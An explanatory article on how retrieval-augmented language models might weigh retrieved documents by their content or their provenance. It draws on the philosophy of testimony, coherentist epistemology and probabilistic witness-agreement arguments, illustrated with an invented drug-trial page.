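# Content-based versus provenance-based assessment of retrieved documents by language models

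## What does it mean to judge a document by its content or by its provenance?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to generate new text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model answers a question using documents as well as what it learned in training. A search step selects a few passages that seem relevant to the question from a collection, such as the web, a company's files or a medical library. The system then adds these passages, called retrieved documents, to the model's input alongside the question.

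Retrieved documents can be wrong. Some are out of date, some contain honest mistakes, and some come from people who want to mislead. Two documents may contradict each other, or one may contradict what the model learned in training. The answer therefore depends on how far the model relies on each document, even if nobody designed a rule for it. ("Believing" a document means no more than this when the reader is a model: the answer follows the document.)

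Content-based assessment judges a document by whether its text is consistent, plausible, and well argued. Provenance-based assessment judges it by who produced it, how they obtained the information, and how the document reached the reader. Human readers do both, often without noticing. Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any statement that someone else offers as true, in speech or in writing, and they have argued for centuries about how much checking a person should do before accepting it.

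### Checking one page both ways

Suppose a user asks whether Velmorin, a new drug for heart failure, keeps patients out of hospital, and the search returns a web page about it. According to the page, Velmorin cut hospital admissions by 40% in a trial of 1,000 patients. Half took the drug and half took a placebo, with 60 admissions in the Velmorin group and 100 in the placebo group. The drug, the trial and the page are all invented for this example.

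A content check can begin with internal consistency. The groups are the same size and 60 is 40% less than 100, so the headline matches the counts. If the page had given 80 admissions for the Velmorin group, a reader could have rejected the headline without knowing any medicine. The reader can also compare the claim with what they already believe. Someone who thinks drugs of this kind usually cut admissions by 10 or 15% will find 40% surprising, and would find 95% very hard to believe. Finally, the reader can assess the quality of the argument. A comparison with a placebo group is much better evidence that the drug made the difference than a count of admissions before and after treatment would be. But the comparison is weak evidence if the sickest patients dropped out of the Velmorin group early, so a careful reader looks for information about dropouts on the page.

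None of these checks can establish that the trial took place, because they use only the words on the page and the reader's existing knowledge. Anyone who can do simple arithmetic can make up counts that agree with a headline. The check on fit can also mislead when the news is true. If Velmorin really were a breakthrough, an accurate page would look less plausible than a false one with a modest figure.

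Provenance checks ask about the people behind the page:

- Competence: does the author know how to run or read a clinical trial?
- Honesty: does the author try to tell the truth?
- Interests: does the author gain if readers believe the claim, as the manufacturer would?
- Access: did the author count the admissions, read the full trial report, or see only a press release?
- Route: is the page the original, or a copy of a copy? "Admissions for heart failure" could easily have become "hospital admissions" along the way.

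A document can pass every provenance check and still report a wrong figure, because honest and capable investigators sometimes get a false result by chance or through an error in their analysis. Most provenance checks also need information from outside the text, such as an entry in a trial registry or the author's record on earlier claims. A reader who has only the text cannot get far with them, and a RAG system may not give the model the publisher, author or date along with the passage.

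### Vigilance towards the source and towards the content

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) draws the same distinction in how people assess one another's claims. It separates vigilance towards the source, which concerns whom to believe, from vigilance towards the content, which concerns what to believe. The paper proposes that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. It argues that people depend heavily on what others tell them, but the interests of speaker and hearer rarely coincide exactly, so hearers would not benefit from listening without some protection. Vigilance is compatible with trust, and the paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still keep half an eye on where everyone is going.

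Sperber and colleagues argue that a reliable source must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it with this audience. Both conditions vary with the topic and the occasion. For example, one can generally trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging sources this finely takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very fast. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that they describe, people rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows that the impressions are quick and stable, but not that they are accurate. Research on lie detection has found that even trained people do badly at spotting liars from their behaviour.

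Vigilance towards content is rarely enough to decide whether to believe a claim. There are exceptions, such as a valid logical proof, which is believable whoever presents it, and the spoken sentence "I am mute", which is unbelievable whoever says it. Readers have to compare most other claims with their background beliefs, which may themselves be wrong, and nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people use the small set of beliefs that came to mind while they were working out what the speaker meant, so the check takes little effort but is imperfect.

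What happens when the check turns up a clash depends on the source. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Becoming a doctor takes many years, so something has to give. If Lucy is unreliable, you can ignore her. If you trust her and were never very sure about Gil's job, you can change your mind about the job. If you are confident of both, then you must give up one of them, and the clash alone does not tell you which. A reader who trusts the journal behind the Velmorin page and also firmly believes that no such drug achieves 40% is in the same position. (Whether agreement among statements can by itself justify belief, as coherentists in epistemology hold, is a further dispute.)

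Arguments can partly overcome distrust, because an audience that can see for itself that a conclusion follows does not need to take the speaker's word for that step. In the Velmorin example, a reader can calculate the 40% reduction from the counts of 100 and 60 without trusting the author, but still has to take the counts themselves on someone's word. PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument* summarises a lecture in which Sperber adds that a speaker can also use an argument to impress or intimidate an audience that cannot properly assess it, as is often the case when experts speak. A dense statistical section may have this effect on a lay reader.

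The route a claim has taken also affects how far it can be trusted. Sperber and colleagues point out that confidence in an original source should fall as the chain of people passing on its information gets longer, since each person's reasons for trusting the previous one could be mistaken. Content also tends to change unnoticed as it is passed on. Wide acceptance is a good reason to believe something only if people came to accept it independently. If twenty websites repeat the Velmorin figure from one press release, a reader who finds all twenty still has one report. Some traditions assess reports mainly by their route. Professional memorizers passed on hadith, the reports of the Prophet Muhammad's sayings and doings, over many generations, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whether a report was accepted as authentic depended on every link in its chain of testimony.

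People also use the order of search results as a rough guide to reliability. Sperber and colleagues discuss Google, which at the time could rank a page partly by counting the links to it, giving more weight to links from important sites. Each link was an implicit judgement that the page was worth something. A RAG search step that ranks passages only by how closely they match the question involves no such judgement. The Velmorin page could come first because it contains the right words.

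### How much checking is required?

Philosophers disagree about whether a reader needs positive reasons to accept testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require a hearer to have positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony reliable, and no undefeated reason to think it false or unlikely to be true. The positive reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony, so they must come from perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists (the encyclopedia calls them non-reductionists) don't require positive reasons, and hold that hearers may accept what people say by default unless they have an undefeated reason not to.

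One form of reductionism requires evidence that testimony in general is reliable. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, a leading anti-reductionist, objected that nobody could gather this evidence. We would have to confirm for ourselves a vast number of facts about subjects such as history and medicine, or rely on other people's testimony, which would be circular.

Elizabeth Fricker accepts that this general project is hopeless, and in *Against Gullibility* (1994) she argues that it is also unnecessary, because the hearer needs grounds only for trusting this speaker about this statement. A speaker is trustworthy in her sense if the statement is sincere and the speaker is competent on the point, so that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. Fricker lets hearers assume sincerity as long as they stay alert for signs of deceit. They may also assume competence on everyday matters that people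 nearly always get right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On subjects where people are often wrong, a hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. The result of a drug trial is surely one of these subjects, so a reader who follows Fricker would have to find out something about whoever wrote the Velmorin page before believing it.

Coady and Tyler Burge instead put the burden on whoever doubts a statement. One argument for their view is that words could hardly have acquired stable shared meanings if most of what people said with them were false. Under Burge's version, the Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept whatever is intelligible and presented as true unless there are stronger reasons against it. A reader of the Velmorin page would then look only for reasons to doubt it, such as a contradiction in the numbers, a retraction,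 or evidence that the author invents trials.

Each side raises a case that is hard for the other to explain. Fricker objects that the default rule seems to let us believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website so long as nothing looks wrong. Critics of reductionism describe a traveller in a strange country who asks a passer-by the way to a hotel. The traveller knows almost nothing about the passer-by, yet it seems reasonable to follow the directions. Some reductionists reply that the setting itself provides evidence. An unfamiliar web page seems much more like the blogger's case than the passer-by's, particularly when its author might have something to sell.

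Fricker's account of conversation also faces a serious objection from psychology, because it relies partly on the hearer's ability to detect insincerity from a speaker's tone and manner. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from research on deception detection that monitoring speakers for trustworthiness does no better than trusting them blindly. The objection has less force against checking a registry or an author's past record, because these checks don't depend on facial expression or tone of voice, which a written page lacks anyway.

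Some anti-reductionists also tell readers to watch for warning signs, which narrows the gap between the two views. Fricker thinks a duty to keep a constant look-out is hardly different from a duty to assess the speaker. The remaining disagreement is mostly about cases where the reader has no evidence either way. If a reader looks into the author of the Velmorin page and finds no reason to trust or distrust them, Burge's principle permits belief and Fricker's does not.

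Being entitled to believe testimony does not make the belief accurate, though. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, explains that on Burge's account the entitlement requires testimony to be reliable in normal conditions, but hearers keep it when conditions become abnormal if they have no reason to suspect the change. A person who unknowingly lives among habitual liars can therefore be fully entitled to many false beliefs. Likewise, such an entitlement would not make a RAG system accurate if its collection were full of fabricated pages.

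### Cases that belong to both kinds

Some evidence involves both content and provenance. Suppose the Velmorin page opens with the line "By Dr Helen Marsh, consultant cardiologist". The line is about provenance, but it is part of the text, and anybody could have typed it. A reader who only notes that it sounds right has checked the content, while one who looks up whether Dr Marsh exists and whether she wrote the page has checked the provenance. The same distinction applies to the claim "peer-reviewed", a list of references, and a description of how the researchers collected their data.

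Conversely, writing style is a feature of the text that can provide evidence about the author. Misused medical terms suggest that no cardiologist wrote the page, and sentences identical to the manufacturer's press release suggest that the information came from the manufacturer. But a writer who knows what readers look for can imitate a specialist's style. Burge makes a more general inference of this kind when he treats an assertion's intelligibility as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that it comes from a rational source. Even if he is right, a reader learns very little from this about whether a particular source ran a trial.

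Content checks can also provide evidence of a source's reliability over time. A reader who has independently confirmed many of a publisher's earlier reports has some reason to trust the next one. Fricker accepts track records as evidence, but she warns against letting the claim being judged change the hearer's estimate of the speaker's reliability. The hearer should weigh the estimate she had before hearing the claim against the other evidence about the claim. Otherwise a reader can easily count the same evidence twice, by trusting the publisher less because 40% seems too high and then rejecting the figure both for being too high and for coming from an unreliable publisher.

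## Does coherence give a reader reason to believe a document?

A reader who knows nothing about a document's author can still check whether the document's statements fit with each other and with other documents. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together in this way. If agreement alone can justify belief, a reader could have good reason to trust a set of documents without knowing where any of them came from.

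Coherentism is one answer to an old puzzle about how beliefs are justified. A student who believes she will pass an exam needs reasons, such as how well she has prepared, and each of those reasons seems to need a further reason. Foundationalists think the chain ends with beliefs that get some support from outside the system of beliefs, for example from perceptual experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Laurence BonJour's 1985 solution was to deny that reasons form a chain. On his view, coherence first justifies a whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is then justified by its place in that system. This is a theory of justification, not truth, so a coherentist can accept that whether Velmorin works depends on the drug and not on anybody's beliefs.

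Coherence in this sense requires more than consistency. In 1946, C. I. Lewis called a set of statements coherent (his word was "congruent") if each one is more probable given all the others than it is by itself. For example, suppose a report states that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these statements follows logically from the other two, but each makes the others more likely. For BonJour, a system of beliefs is more coherent if it has more and stronger inferential links between beliefs, and less coherent if it splits into unconnected parts or leaves anomalies unexplained. He said little about how to weigh these criteria when they conflict.

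### Agreeing witnesses

*What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) starts from a common situation in which an inquirer has reports from sources that may not be trustworthy, and has little to go on except how well the reports agree. Lewis gave the standard example, in which several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story. Each report alone may do little to support the story, which may have been improbable to begin with. But a false witness could have told any of a vast number of stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if several of them told the same one, whereas their agreement is unsurprising if they are telling the truth.

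Lewis thought the argument works only if each report has some credibility of its own, however slight. Without that, he wrote, no amount of agreement would help. A novel can be very detailed and coherent without giving anyone a reason to take its contents as fact.

BonJour replied that Lewis's own example shows the opposite. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if we know they are all habitual liars. On this view, a reader could start with documents that individually give no reason for belief and end up with good reason to believe whatever they agree on, provided the documents are independent of one another.

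In Keith Lehrer's version of coherentism, which doesn't rely on agreement among reports, a person is justified in accepting a claim if it coheres with the relevant part of what she already accepts. By this he means that she can meet the objections an imaginative critic might raise. If she thinks she sees a tree, the critic may suggest that she is hallucinating, or that she couldn't tell a hallucination from a real tree. A critic of the Velmorin page could similarly object that the trial never took place, or that the reader can't tell a page about a real trial from a page about an invented one. To answer either objection, the reader would need to accept something about the author or about pages of this sort, so Lehrer's coherentism still seems to require her to consider provenance.

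### Coherent systems that are false

There are two traditional objections to the view that coherence alone is enough reason to believe a document. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it doesn't show whether they match anything outside them. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system, there could be another that is equally coherent but incompatible with it. For example, we could change the Velmorin page's drug group admissions from 60 to 98 and its headline figure from 40% to 2%, leaving the placebo group at 100 admissions. The new page would be as coherent as the original, but at most one of them could be right.

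Most influential coherentists try to avoid these objections by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour, for instance, relied on "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which simply occur to a person, as perceptual beliefs do. If such beliefs have some credibility before the person considers how well they agree, the theory is what philosophers call weak foundationalism, on which coherence can strengthen existing support but cannot create it. Lewis accepted that beliefs close to experience have this initial credibility, but BonJour denied that his theory needed it.

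Coherentists can also reply that their theory concerns a person's beliefs, not texts. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, is sympathetic to this reply, since coherentism doesn't imply that a novel's coherence makes its contents probable. The reply may well protect coherentism, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to judge a document by its coherence.

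### What agreement does to the probability of a claim

In 1997, Michael Huemer expressed the disagreement between Lewis and BonJour in terms of probability, and Olsson later gave a more general proof. Let A be the claim, E1 the fact that a first witness reports A, and E2 the fact that a second witness reports A. P(A | E1) is the probability of A given the first report. The argument makes two assumptions.

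- No individual credibility: neither report alone changes the probability of the claim. P(A | E1) = P(A), and P(A | E2) = P(A).
- Conditional independence: once the truth or falsity of A is fixed, one report does not affect the probability of the other. P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A), and P(E2 | E1, not-A) = P(E2 | not-A).

Requiring that one report have no effect on the probability of the other would be too strict, as Poston (2021) explains in *Coherence & Confirmation* with the example of a leak in his bathroom. If his son reports a leak, Poston should expect his daughter to report one too, because both children are responding to the same leak, even if neither copied the other. Conditional independence allows for this and excludes only a connection between the reports that does not come from the leak itself.

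The conclusion follows in four steps:

1. If a report leaves the probability of A unchanged, then by Bayes's theorem the report is exactly as likely when A is false as when A is true. So P(E1 | A) = P(E1 | not-A), and the same holds for E2. In other words, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.
2. By conditional independence, the probability of getting both reports if A is true is P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | A). If A is false, it is P(E1 | not-A) × P(E2 | not-A).
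3. By step 1 these two products are equal, so the pair of reports also has a likelihood ratio of 1.
4. Therefore P(A | E1, E2) = P(A). The agreement has not changed the probability of the claim.

Adding more witnesses only adds more factors of 1. It makes no difference how specific the story is or how closely the witnesses agree.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims like the one about Velmorin are true, so a claim picked at random has a 0.1 probability of being true. If two independent websites each publish 30% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, they will have 9 true claims and 81 false ones in common. A claim that appears on both sites therefore still has a 0.1 probability of being true, because 9 of the 90 shared claims are true.

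Now suppose the sites are slightly better, and each publishes 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. The table gives the average number of claims that would appear in each situation.

| Where the claim appears | True claims | False claims | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sites, ratio 1 | 9 | 81 | 0.1 |
| One site, ratio 3 | 60 | 180 | 0.25 |
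| Two independent sites, ratio 3 | 36 | 36 | 0.5 |
| Three independent sites, ratio 3 | 21.6 | 7.2 | 0.75 |
| Three copies of a report from one site, ratio 3 | 60 | 180 | 0.25 |

Lewis was right that weak reports can add up quickly. If one of the better sites publishes the claim, it is still probably false, with a 0.25 probability of being true, but if three such sites publish it independently, the probability rises to 0.75. In the last row, as in the earlier case of twenty websites with one press release, the other two sites copy the claim whenever the first publishes it, so the probability stays at 0.25.

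The result about witnesses without credibility can still seem wrong. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Twenty witnesses independently name Smith, though each could have named any of the other nine. If none of the witnesses has individual credibility, the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 0.1.

Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji resolve the puzzle by looking at what a witness with no credibility would have to be like. If each witness either always tells the truth or always lies, and a liar picks at random from the nine false answers, a witness who is equally likely to be a liar or a truth-teller is rather good evidence. She names Smith half the time if he is guilty, but only one time in 18 if he is innocent, because she must be a liar and must also happen to pick him. Her likelihood ratio is 9, so her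 word alone raises the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to 0.5. To have no credibility, she would have to be nine times more likely to be a liar than a truth-teller. Three liars would all pick an innocent Smith only one time in 729, but three witnesses with no credibility are also 729 times more likely to be all liars than all truth-tellers, so they are exactly as likely to all name Smith if he is innocent as if he is guilty.

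### Did the proof refute BonJour?

Roche thinks the proof refutes a claim that BonJour never made. On Roche's reading, BonJour says that a report has no credibility if the claim's probability is 0.5 after the report, and negative credibility if it is lower. A witness who raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5 would have no credibility in this sense, although two such witnesses would raise it to 0.9. The websites with a ratio of 3 would have negative credibility, although three of them together still make the claim probable. If this is what BonJour meant, he and Lewis could both be right.

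The point about habitual liars holds only up to a limit. If sources lie often enough, their agreement is evidence against what they agree on. For example, if each witness were 19 times more likely to be a liar than a truth-teller, one accusation would lower the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.05, and a second would lower it to about 0.02.

Olsson reads BonJour differently. He takes the distinguishing mark of BonJour's theory to be that reports need no credibility of their own, but argues that BonJour cannot avoid giving them some. A person who starts out ignorant of whether her sources are reliable will presumably treat "reliable" and "unreliable" as equally likely, and when there are more than two possible answers, this already gives each report a likelihood ratio above 1. Roche responds that coherentists can accept this. They deny that a belief can be justified without support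 from other beliefs, but they can allow that an unsupported belief is a good indicator of the truth. He borrows BonJour's case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who doesn't know he is one and finds himself believing that the President is in New York. A coherentist would call Norman's belief unjustified, yet the fact that he has it makes it much more likely that the President is there. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Olsson's 2005 book *Against Coherence* doubts that a genuine coherentist can accept individual credibility. Whether the view still counts as coherentism matters little to someone assessing documents, because Roche's defence relies on reports having some connection with the truth, and a reader of anonymous pages doesn't know whether they have one.

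Huemer has since changed his mind about his proof, although he still finds coherentism implausible. In a 2011 paper, which he summarises in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he argues that conditional independence is a stronger condition than coherentists need. It was meant to exclude cases where one witness learns what the other will say and repeats it. Huemer's weaker replacement requires only that, given that the first witness asserts the claim, the second is more likely to assert it if it is true than if it is false. Reports that meet this condition can raise the probability of the claim when they agree, even if they have no credibility individually.

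However, the weaker condition also allows a claim to become more probable when neither site publishes it, which no coherentist would want. Suppose each of two sites publishes the Velmorin claim 30% of the time whether or not it is true, but both publish it 20% of the time if it is true and only 9% if it is false. If both publish it, its probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.2. But these figures also imply that the chance that neither publishes it is 60% if it is true and 49% if it is false. Its probability therefore also rises if neither publishes it, to about 0.12.

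Huemer's solution is to redefine individual credibility as well. In his sense, a report lacks credibility if it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged when the other witness does not confirm it, so that P(A | E1, not-E2) = P(A). Two agreeing reports can then raise the probability of the claim even though one unconfirmed report does not.

With this rescue, Huemer seems to concede a good deal to Lewis. A reader who has heard only the first witness doesn't yet know whether the second will confirm the story. If the second witness confirms it, the probability goes up, and if not, it stays where it began. The reader's present estimate must be an average of the two, so it is already higher than it was before the first witness spoke. By the original definition, the first report therefore has individual credibility after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the original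 definition remains the most widely used, and that conditional independence has worked well in many other areas, so Huemer's version of coherentism is consistent but somewhat removed from how people normally apply probability.

Poston accepts the proof but disputes the conclusion that Huemer and Olsson drew from it. He recalls seeing an odd shadow one night in his two-year-old son's bedroom. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old sister said "Oh, it's a snake" while the two were playing. None of these events alone would have made Poston suspect a snake, since shadows are common and his children constantly pretended to see animals. Together they made him take the possibility seriously enough to empty the room, and he found a snake. Poston concludes that noticing the coherence of several reports can make each of them relevant when it wasn't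 before. The proof implies that reports must be individually relevant for their agreement to count, but not that anyone must have recognised their relevance first.

This is a fair point about the order in which people come to believe things, but the reports still need a connection to the facts. The girl's remark was evidence because she had probably seen the snake, whether or not her father realised it at the time. The coherence of the reports also led him to search the room, which settled the matter.

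Duddy (2013) argues in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* that the impossibility results don't apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Such details seem to make testimony more believable in ordinary life. If two witnesses to a robbery both mention that the robber dropped a green umbrella, a listener will find it hard to believe that each invented it separately. In documents, though, shared details are also a classic sign of copying. Two pages that misspell the name of the same Velmorin investigator probably have a common source.

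### Thagard's account of testimony

A more radical reply to the proof is to stop measuring coherence by probability. The philosopher Paul Thagard defines it by explanation instead. In his theory of explanatory coherence, a hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains. Hypotheses that together explain something also cohere with one another, but less strongly when the explanation needs more of them. Contradictory statements "incohere", and so do rival explanations of the same fact unless something connects them. Similar explanations of similar facts support each other.

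Thagard applied the theory to testimony in 2005. He proposed that people accept a claim more or less automatically if it is consistent with their beliefs and its source is credible. If either condition fails, they reflect and look for the most coherent explanation of everything they know, including the fact that this person made this claim. He meant this as both a description of how people respond to testimony and advice on how to do so. A cardiologist who finds the Velmorin result in a journal she trusts, and has no reason to think it too good to be true, would believe it. If the 40% figure seemed unbelievable to her, she would consider what else could explain the report, such as chance or an author paid by the manufacturer.

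*Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) describes ECHO, Thagard's computer program for making this kind of comparison. A person first has to enter the propositions and specify which ones explain or contradict which, because ECHO does not read documents. The program represents each proposition as a unit in a network. Units that cohere have a positive link between them (the default weight is 0.04), and units that incohere have a negative link (−0.06). Each unit has an activation between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance). All units start at 0 except a special evidence unit, which stays at 1 and has a positive link to every proposition that describes an observation.

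ECHO then updates all the units repeatedly. In each round, a unit loses 5% of its activation and gains or loses some through its links, according to the weight of each link and the activation of the unit at the other end. In the first round, the activation of an observation linked to the evidence unit rises from 0 to 0.04. In the second, it rises to about 0.08, and the activation of a hypothesis that explains the observation begins to rise too. Rival hypotheses lower each other's activation. After enough rounds the network usually settles, and ECHO accepts the propositions with positive activation and rejects those with negative activation.

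Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, defends BonJour with a simplified version of this model that replaces the repeated updating with a count. A set of decisions about which propositions to accept scores one point for each cohering pair in which both are accepted, and one point for each conflicting pair in which one is accepted and the other rejected. With a single witness of unknown reliability, the hypothesis that she is truthful and the hypothesis that she is misleading each score 2, because either would explain her report. Poston takes the tie to mean that one report has no effect.

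When two witnesses agree, an explanation has to cover more evidence: each report, the match between them, and the lack of any observed contact between the witnesses. Under Poston's rules, the explanation that both are truthful and independent covers all of this and scores 12. The main rival, that both are misleading and have colluded, scores 11 because it doesn't explain the lack of observed contact. Without that piece of evidence, the two explanations tie at 11.

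Poston concludes that the proof against BonJour reflects the probabilistic framework and does not carry over to Thagard's. He agrees that coherence is sometimes worthless. If two witnesses each decide what to report by flipping a coin, both frameworks imply that their agreement is no evidence. But a reader who doesn't know how witnesses produce their reports can treat truthfulness as one possible explanation, and agreement can support that explanation. In his view, the Bayesian proof goes wrong by assuming that each witness still has no credibility after the reader learns that they agree.

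The argument shows that BonJour's idea can work in a different formal model, but it is less clear whether that model describes good reasoning. A tie between "truthful" and "misleading" most naturally means even odds, which would be a large increase for a claim that began at a probability of 0.1. In that case the single report did have credibility in Huemer's original sense, and Poston's model agrees with Roche's reading of BonJour more than it contradicts the proof. The argument also depends heavily on the absence of observed contact. Investigators can rely on that absence if they have kept two suspects in separate rooms, but a reader who sees no link between two web pages has much weaker evidence that they are independent, because copying a press release leaves no trace unless the author mentions it.

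Thagard's theory is not pure coherentism because its program, ECHO, has a special evidence unit. The unit implements a principle that Thagard calls data priority, which gives statements describing observations some acceptability of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classes the theory as weak foundationalism. Thagard accepts that observations can be wrong, and ECHO can reject one that coheres only with propositions it also rejects. He justifies data priority by experience, which has taught us that our observations are usually right. He adds that, for similar reasons, we have some confidence in the experimental results that carefully refereed journals publish. This confidence rests on a judgement about provenance, and someone who uses the theory to assess documents needs to make such judgements before running ECHO.

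It also matters which statement the reader treats as data. A reader of the Velmorin page has observed only that the page gives a figure of 60 admissions, not the admissions themselves. If she treats the figure itself as data, she has already decided to trust the author, and the headline will look well supported because it fits a number that the same author supplied. If she treats as data only the fact that the page contains the figure, then "the author counted 60 admissions" and "the author made the figure up" are competing explanations, and she needs evidence from elsewhere to choose between them.

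### Which documents count as separate reports?

The witness argument is about several people who could have disagreed, so it usually doesn't apply to the sentences of a single document. Whoever wrote the Velmorin page chose the headline, the counts and the group sizes, and could see each while writing the others. If the author invented the first count, the second would still match the headline, so the sentences are not conditionally independent. Their agreement shows little more than that the author was consistent. One author can pass on several independent reports, for example by quoting three hospitals that each counted their own admissions. But then the reader has to trust that the author quoted three real hospitals accurately and left out none that found something else.

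The proof concerns witnesses who make identical claims, which actual witnesses rarely do. James van Cleve points out that coherence is usually looser. His example is a set of memories and observations about a commotion in the night, a smell of skunk, a lid that was on the dustbin at bedtime, and rubbish all over the ground in the morning. No two have the same content, but together they suggest that a skunk has visited. Documents can fit together in the same way, for instance if one describes a fall in admissions and another describes how a drug relieves strain on the heart. According to Roche, Olsson has argued that witnesses who testify to different claims also need some individual credibility.

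A better measure of coherence also cannot show how strongly agreement supports a claim if it is based only on content. Shogenji proposed dividing the probability that all the statements are true together by the product of their separate probabilities. For three documents that make the same claim, with a prior probability of 0.1, this gives 0.1 divided by 0.001, or 100. The score is the same whether the documents are independent or two are copies of the third, although in the earlier table the claim had a probability of 0.75 with independent documents and 0.25 with copies. Huemer makes a similar point with a single witness who asserts something twice. Two independent witnesses who assert it once each produce the same content, but the single witness's repetition adds no support, so the difference is in the provenance of the reports.

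Whether sources are independent also depends on the claim. Suppose two journalists who have never been in touch read the report of the Velmorin trial, and both write that the drug cut admissions by 40%. Their agreement is strong evidence that neither misread the report, but they are not independent witnesses to what the drug does, because if the trial reached a wrong result by chance, both will repeat it. If the claim has a prior probability of 0.1 and the trial has a likelihood ratio of 3, accounts of that trial can't raise the probability above 0.25, however many journalists write them. A second trial with the same likelihood ratio, but different patients and investigators, could raise it to 0.5.

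Even fully independent sources need some credibility for their agreement to support a claim. Roche notes, citing Catherine Elgin, that if every witness had a strong motive to accuse Smith and no motive to accuse anyone else, their agreement would not be surprising even if they never spoke to one another. Similarly, two clinics that sell Velmorin might separately decide to advertise a 40% reduction. If each would have published the figure whether or not it was true, each clinic's claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

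Identical sentences or shared mistakes can reveal copying, but different wording is much weaker evidence of independence, because one person can easily write the same story five ways. For better evidence, a reader has to find out who wrote each document and what they had access to, which often means tracing the documents back to the trial or press release they rely on. A model that receives only the text of three passages cannot calculate whether the claim's probability should be 0.25 or 0.75. The calculation is also harder if the reader doesn't know the likelihood ratios in advance and has to judge a source's reliability partly from what it has published.

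## Why do fluent fabrications pass content checks?

The strength of the evidence from passing a content check depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of true documents that pass divided by the share of false documents that pass. A pass is strong evidence of truth if false documents usually fail, but almost worthless if they pass nearly as often as true ones. Fluent fabrications are false documents written well enough to look true, so the more of them there are among the false documents, the closer the ratio gets to 1.

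Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents, 800 true and 200 fabricated, and 95% of the true ones pass a content check. The rest fail because they contain typing errors or report something accurate but surprising. The table shows what happens as fabrications improve.

| Fabrications that pass | True documents that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a document that passes is true |
|---|---|---|---|
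| 20 of 200 (10%) | 760 | 9.5 | 0.97 |
| 60 of 200 (30%) | 760 | 3.2 | 0.93 |
| 120 of 200 (60%) | 760 | 1.6 | 0.86 |
| 180 of 200 (90%) | 760 | 1.06 | 0.81 |

A document picked at random from this collection is true with probability 0.80. If 30% of fabrications pass the check, a document that passes is true with probability 0.93, which is a useful improvement. If 90% pass, the probability is 0.81, so the reader learns almost nothing from a pass. At that rate the check also does harm, because it rejects 40 true documents and only 20 fabricated ones.

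Fabrications pass more often when plausible text is easy to write. Writing a convincing fake of the Velmorin page used to take an afternoon and knowledge of how researchers report drug trials. Many fabricators lacked the knowledge or the time, so polished technical writing was some evidence of a knowledgeable author. A language model can now produce such a page in seconds. This can also increase the share of documents that are fabricated. If fabrications made up half of the collection and 90% of them passed, a document that passed would be true with probability 0.51.

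Running more checks of the same quality doesn't help much. Ten independent checks, each with a ratio of 1.06, would still leave the probability below 0.9. The checks would hardly be independent, since an author who makes the counts agree will probably get the medical terms right too.

### Which flaws can a check find?

Content checks still catch many false documents. They can find contradictions, such as a headline that doesn't match the counts, and impossible numbers, such as a claim that 37% of 20 patients improved (seven patients would be 35% and eight would be 40%). They can also find conflicts with well-established facts, such as a normal resting heart rate given as 700 beats a minute. In each case the author has made a mistake that a reader can see.

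An author who invents something possible can avoid such mistakes. The altered Velmorin page, with its 2% reduction, was as coherent as the original. Only the trial's records, or someone who has seen them, could show which page is right, if either is.

Invented quotations and events also pass content checks when they are plausible. A quotation in which Dr Marsh, a cardiologist, calls the result "larger than we expected" will pass if it is the kind of thing a cardiologist might say. A report that a hospital has begun to prescribe the drug will pass because hospitals do begin to prescribe drugs. A reader's knowledge of medicine rules out some stories, but a fabricator can choose any of the vast number that remain.

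### New and obscure claims

How many accounts a reader can rule out depends on the topic. Someone who reads a false claim about the boiling point of water can compare it with many things they already know. But most readers know nothing that would contradict a false claim about a trial that ended last week or the year a village rebuilt its bridge. A true claim on the same subject would be just as unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity does not help the reader tell them apart.

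Content checks are limited partly by a language model's training cutoff, because its only information about later events is what somebody puts in its input. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues (2025), which found that models are more susceptible to misinformation about events after the cutoff. Guo and colleagues also found that models sometimes go along with a false premise even when they have the relevant knowledge.

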